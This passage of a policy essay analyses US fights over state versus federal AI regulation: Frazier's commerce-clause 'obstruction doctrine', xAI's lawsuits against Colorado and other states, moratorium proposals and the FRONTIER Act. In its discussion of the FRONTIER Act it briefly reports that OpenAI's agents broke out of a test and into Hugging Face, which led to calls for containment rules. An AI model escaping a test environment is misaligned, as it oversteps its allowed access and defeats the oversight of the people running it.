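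Frazier hopes his doctrine will last longer than balancing tests, which he thinks change with judges' ideology. But Chief Justice Harlan Stone, who wrote *Southern Pacific*, had earlier called for judges in such cases to consider "all the facts and circumstances". In *Southern Pacific*, the Court weighed the burden on railroads against a safety benefit it considered slight. A judge who followed these precedents would still be weighing burdens against benefits.

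The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* gives another reason for doubt. It was written before Frazier's paper and is aimed at President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. It argues that commerce clause doctrine "does not presume national uniformity" and treats differences among state laws as normal unless compliance is truly infeasible or a law protects local businesses. Frazier could accept this as an account of current doctrine and say that it shows why courts need the obstruction doctrine. He would then have to defend it as a change in the law, though he presents it as a recovery of old principles.

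### xAI's suit against Colorado

On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports. But a private company was the first to bring a commerce clause claim against Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205. The law mainly regulated how AI is used, though it also put duties on developers. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

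xAI sued on April 9, before the law took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes two commerce clause claims alongside others about free speech, vagueness and equal protection. One concerns extraterritoriality. The law protected Colorado residents without requiring them to be in Colorado, so xAI might have been liable if a clinic in another state used its model, Grok, in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan.

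To get around *Pork Producers*, xAI relies on a footnote in which the Court distinguished laws that merely affect other states from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere "by those with no connection to the State". This argument is more careful than Frazier's, but xAI has a connection to Colorado. It states in its complaint that it does business there and that Grok has many registered users in the state. The clinic example is stronger, though a court could address it by narrowing the law instead of striking it all down.

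xAI's other claim relies on *Pike* balancing. The company says it would have to change Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, to prevent a harm for which Colorado's legislature cited no evidence and which other laws already address. This is Frazier's argument about training put into a legal complaint, more than three months before he published the obstruction doctrine. xAI even compares AI to the internet, railroads and highways as something that needs a "cohesive national scheme of regulation", borrowing the phrase from a 1999 decision of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado.

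When that case was decided, courts doubted that websites could treat users differently based on where they lived. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this assumption is out of date, citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. But *Paxton* was a free-speech case, and checking a user's location is much easier than retraining a model. A court considering xAI's claim would need evidence on whether filters or other local changes to Grok could satisfy Colorado's law.

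The federal government joined the suit on April 24 but did not make a commerce clause argument. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the government's complaint does not mention the law's effects on other states.

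The judge's order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. Equal protection was therefore the easiest basis for joining the case, so the government's omission of the commerce claims does not show that it thought they were weak, though it did not strengthen them either.

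On April 27, with the parties' agreement, a magistrate judge put the case on hold. Colorado may not penalize violations that occur before the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and Colorado soon passed one, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law drops the original's extensive duties to manage risks and assess impacts. It requires companies to tell consumers when they use automated technology to make important decisions about them, and to explain unfavorable results. Consumers can correct inaccurate data and, for some decisions, ask for human review.

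The original law never took effect. Its replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it. xAI may find its *Pike* claim harder to make against the new law, because the notices and human review it requires are less likely to force xAI to retrain Grok than the original law's duty to prevent discrimination.

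xAI must file its request for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. The rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for changes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. If Colorado finishes them on its January 1 deadline, xAI will have until late January. The court docket showed no injunction request and no ruling on any of the claims by mid-November. Colorado did narrow its law after xAI sued, but its governor and attorney general had wanted changes long before, so the lawsuit was not the only cause.

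### Other lawsuits, and none yet against SB 53 or the RAISE Act

xAI has also sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. This law is more like SB 53 than Colorado's is, because it makes developers publish information. A district court refused to block it, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 California urged the appeals court to uphold that decision, arguing that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. That is the language of free-speech law, not of the commerce clause.

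xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, relying only on the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge denied an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI is one of the few companies subject to the main duties of both laws, and it has sued three states over other AI rules. Perhaps it thinks publishing and reporting cost too little to justify a lawsuit, or that it would lose. A company could still sue once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. But Hochul signed the final text in March, so a company that then asked for an emergency order might have to explain why it had waited,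 as xAI had to in Minnesota.

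## What Frazier wants Congress to do, and the objections

Congress can displace state AI laws even if they are constitutional, so Frazier's advice to Congress doesn't depend on his constitutional argument. He only has to show that national rules, or a pause on state laws, would be better policy. He and Thierer made that case in *1,000 AI Bills*, their May 2025 Lawfare essay.

### The number of bills, the cost of compliance and China

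Frazier and Thierer reported that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, the vast majority of them in the states. Very few of the bills they discuss concerned frontier models. They name SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, and similar proposals in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. They also object to algorithmic discrimination bills in dozens of states, but welcome some other bills, such as plans to study AI or use it in government.

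Other counts are similar. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined were about uses rather than model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in a Carnegie Endowment study called *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, many of them about fake sexual images or political advertising. In September 2025 they knew of only three states considering bills on the severe risks of the most advanced models. The 1,000 bills show that legislators were keen to regulate AI, but not that frontier developers faced a patchwork of state laws.

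Frazier and Thierer rely on politicians' and companies' predictions about compliance costs. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed his state's AI law despite misgivings, warned of "a complex compliance regime". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer argue that startups and open-source developers would suffer most because they have fewer lawyers, but they don't estimate the cost.

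This argument is plausible for a law like Colorado's original one, which covered many kinds of business. It applies poorly to the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to very large developers. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, June 2025) used the RAISE Act to illustrate costs that add up for "smaller labs and startups", though the bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power. Frazier makes a more careful argument in *Preempting Fragmentation*, where he accepts that many state laws target large models but thinks complicated rules discourage investment in AI generally and so keep startups out. That could happen, though he gives no investment figures to show that it has.

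The essay's evidence on China consists mostly of statements by American officials that the United States must win the AI race. Frazier (2025) later argues, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, that second-rate AI would leave the country less able to counter cyberattacks, AI-guided weapons and Russian deepfakes. That is a good reason to worry about rules that slow American labs down, but it doesn't show that publishing a safety framework slows them down much.

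Eight state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, answered the essay in a joint letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, which New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez posted on her Senate page. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues predict that neither the United States nor China will win the AI race, because both build similar models with similar methods. They add that China regulates AI more than the United States does and has caught up anyway. If so, regulation does not necessarily make a country fall behind, but predicting a tie is a weak basis for policy. They also criticize Frazier and Thierer for never estimating the cost of regulation, but they call that cost modest without estimating it themselves.

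### Preemption or a pause

Frazier and Thierer proposed that Congress expressly preempt state AI rules by setting a national standard and stating in the law that it overrides them. If that proved too difficult, Congress could pass a "learning period" moratorium, blocking new state AI rules for a set time while policymakers studied the subject. Either way, they would accept some light federal duties, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems, or basic good practices that companies follow in return for protection from lawsuits. But they called these details "secondary" to taking the power to regulate away from the states.

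Their main precedents come from the early internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state rules that prevented anyone from providing telecommunications services. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce, at first for three years and later permanently. They also cite a 2004 moratorium on rules for commercial human spaceflight, but it restrained federal regulators, so it offers little support for restraining states.

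The House soon went much further than either internet law. On May 22, 2025, it passed H.R. 1, a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, or that treated it like comparable technology. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

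In the Senate, supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, as Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism*. The broadband program was worth $42 billion, so O'Donoghue expected many states to give up regulating AI rather than lose their share. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

Frazier was still defending it on June 30. He argued that a premature state law would be hard to repeal because auditors and large labs would profit from it and fight to keep it. His example was the auditing industry that the RAISE Act would create, but New York's legislators had removed the audit requirement three weeks earlier. Since then, New York has narrowed the act again, and Colorado has replaced its AI law. Early AI laws have therefore been easier to change than Frazier expected, though both changes came before the original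 laws took effect, when the interests he fears had had little time to form.

### The line between development and use

After the Senate vote, Frazier drafted a narrower proposal, the UNITE-AI Act, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*. This model statute would block state laws on "AI innovation" for three years. The term covers designing and training models and deciding how to release them. States could not license developers, restrict releases or require safety tests, but they could regulate how people use AI in schools, hospitals, hiring or policing. This was a concession, since in May he and Thierer had wanted to keep exceptions to a minimum.

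The line is clear in simple cases. A school district that decides when teachers may use AI does not change how anyone trains a model. The International Center for Law & Economics gives a harder example, a state law that makes a model's developer liable, along with the swindler, for fraud committed with the model. The law concerns fraud, which is a use, but the developer may be able to protect itself only by changing the model. The center concludes that such a law is in practice a rule about models.

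Colorado's original law was another such case. It mainly governed uses of AI, but Frazier objected that it affected how models answer questions. Deepfakes raise the same difficulty. Under his bill, a state could require a campaign to label AI-generated images in its advertisements. If the state instead required developers to build watermarks into their models, users everywhere might get the watermarks.

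Under Frazier's bill, courts would consider three factors in unclear cases: whether a law mainly addresses local concerns, whether it requires changes to a model's design or training, and how its interstate impact compares with its local benefits. The last factor is close to *Pike* balancing, so judges would still do the kind of weighing he distrusts. SB 53 would be a difficult case. The bill's broad ban would probably cover it because it governs developers, but California could point out that it does not require anyone to change a model.

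A state could ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a waiver to enforce a blocked law. It would have to show that the law had significant local benefits, had minimal effects elsewhere, and did not simply duplicate another state's efforts. The last condition would count against a state that copied another state's law, as New York did with SB 53, even though copying reduces the patchwork of state laws.

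Any law with a waiver would expire within 18 months, which Frazier considers roughly the time between major advances in AI models. The state would have to collect data on the law's effects and publish a review. He encourages states to add similar sunset clauses and reviews to their rules on AI use, because he thinks most so-called policy experiments lack a hypothesis or an end date. He gives SB 53 credit for requiring regular reassessment of its definitions.

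Congress could encourage sunset clauses and reviews without preempting state laws. They would suit laws whose effects appear quickly better than laws against catastrophic risk. Eighteen months is long enough to measure what companies spend on compliance, but far too short to learn whether a law has prevented a rare disaster.

Frazier also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which the government relaxes some rules while a company tests a product under its supervision. His bill mentions them only briefly, as an alternative that NIST could help states consider. He and Thierer had earlier praised a similar program in Utah, where companies and a state office develop safeguards for particular uses of AI. This approach could work well for an AI therapist or tutor, but it is less obvious how a state would supervise a trial of a frontier model whose developer plans to release it nationwide.

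### Preempting first and regulating later

The UNITE-AI Act would give NIST no power to regulate developers beyond running the waiver program, and it would impose no safety duties. Unless Congress passed another law, frontier developers could spend three years without binding rules specific to them, apart from any state laws that received waivers. The old state laws would not automatically return afterward, so state legislators would have to pass new ones or get Congress to revive the old ones.

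In *AI Federalism*, Bullock agrees with Frazier that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, that Congress would ideally take the lead on it, and that premature regulation can do lasting harm. But Bullock objects to preempting a broad range of laws before anyone knows what federal policy will be. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state rules on "rates, routes, or services", but left alone state laws on airport zoning, damaged luggage and much else. A ban on state regulation of electricity as broad as the AI moratorium, passed when the technology was new, would have left the licensing of electricians to federal officials.

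Bullock would limit preemption to the subjects Congress addresses. A federal law on whistleblowers and transparency at frontier labs could displace SB 53's provisions on those subjects, but should leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. If Congress wants neither level of government to regulate something, it should make that decision for the specific subject, after seeing what state laws do. Bullock also prefers short preemption periods, and thinks even three years may be too long, since ChatGPT was not yet public three years before the article appeared.

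Frazier and Thierer had already replied to the charge of "preemption without protection". They say that when Congress displaced state rules in the 1990s, it did not replace them with a new tax or regulatory regime, and that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products still apply to AI. These precedents are weaker than Frazier and Thierer suggest. As O'Donoghue notes, the Internet Tax Freedom Act covered only taxes, while the moratorium would have covered a whole sector. The telecommunications industry already had a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission.

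Their point about existing law answers some of the moratorium's critics well. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that the moratorium would undo every state privacy law, but its exceptions would have protected general privacy laws that treated AI like other technology. The point is a poor answer on catastrophic risk, because consumer protection and liability law mostly operate after someone has been harmed, and a general privacy law would not require a lab to tell officials that its model had escaped control. Frazier replies that slowing American labs is also dangerous, because the country needs advanced AI for its defense. That may justify light rules, but it is not a reason to wait for Congress before requiring incident reports.

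A pure moratorium could also be unconstitutional. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates private parties. Frazier's bill might survive if courts read it as giving developers a right to build models free of state rules, but a law that imposed real federal duties would be safer.

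Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. One of their examples gives Frazier some support, because it shows that a single state can provoke preemption. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after its law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that overrode it. But Congress supplied a replacement and acted after Vermont had passed its law, and its speed suggests that it doesn't need to ban state laws in advance.

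Gonzalez and colleagues accuse Frazier and Thierer of offering a "false choice" between a coherent national law and a patchwork of state laws, because the likely alternative to state laws is no law. In June 2025, Frazier called the lack of a comprehensive federal law "a feature, not a bug" because it left time for public debate. By December he was writing that "Congress must act". In July 2026 he argued that the Constitution may require the country to have no rule at all.

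It is consistent to believe that only Congress may regulate frontier models and to hope that it will, but these positions work against each other politically. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. If courts adopted the obstruction doctrine, labs would no longer fear state rules and would lose much of their reason to accept the national framework Frazier says he wants.

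### The executive order and the federal bills

After Congress failed to pass a moratorium, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that created the Justice Department task force on state AI laws. Frazier defended the order in *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*. He wrote that states may set speed limits and license drivers but should not interfere with engine design. He compared California's frontier rules to a ban on Montanans driving trucks with V8 engines. But California's SB 53 is closer to requiring the manufacturer to publish its safety plans.

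Frazier's claim that the order gave the attorney general no new powers is stronger. The task force can only ask courts to strike down state laws, and by December 2026 no court had ruled against one as a result of its work. A national rule still had to come from Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like Frazier's proposal, it targeted state rules on AI development and left rules on use alone. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike Frazier's bill, it would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with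 penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Safety groups objected to the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it turned the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling". The draft also split Democrats, and a leading House Democrat undercut it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that the revision took account of critics who had found the draft's preemption too broad. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reports. This appears to cover existing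 laws too, since the office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statutes it has in mind.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1 as the House passed it, May 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | 10 years | None |
| Frazier's UNITE-AI Act, September 2025 | Laws on developing and releasing models | 3 years | None |
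| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, with daily penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the sponsor's summary | Frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports and compliance with emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act comes close to what Bullock recommends, because most of the state duties it would override are of kinds it replaces with federal ones. It is much stricter than the light rules Frazier and Thierer had in mind. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit, a requirement the two had criticized in an early version of the RAISE Act. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed evaluator to monitor how they handle risks. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or release if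 it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill might also let states ban risky releases, as SB 1047 would have done, which is the kind of rule Frazier has most reason to oppose. Such a ban is not obviously a duty about transparency, audits or incident reports. A developer could argue that it conflicted with the commerce secretary's emergency powers, but the sponsors could avoid that dispute by addressing release bans directly.

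In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI preferred the bill to the draft but did not endorse it as written. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted in August to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also pressed for a committee vote in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

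Bills not passed by the end of this Congress will lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers when the next Congress meets in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard could follow. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Such a bill would still need President Trump's signature and probably 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans would probably have to accept binding duties on AI companies, and Democrats would have to decide how much state authority to give up in return.
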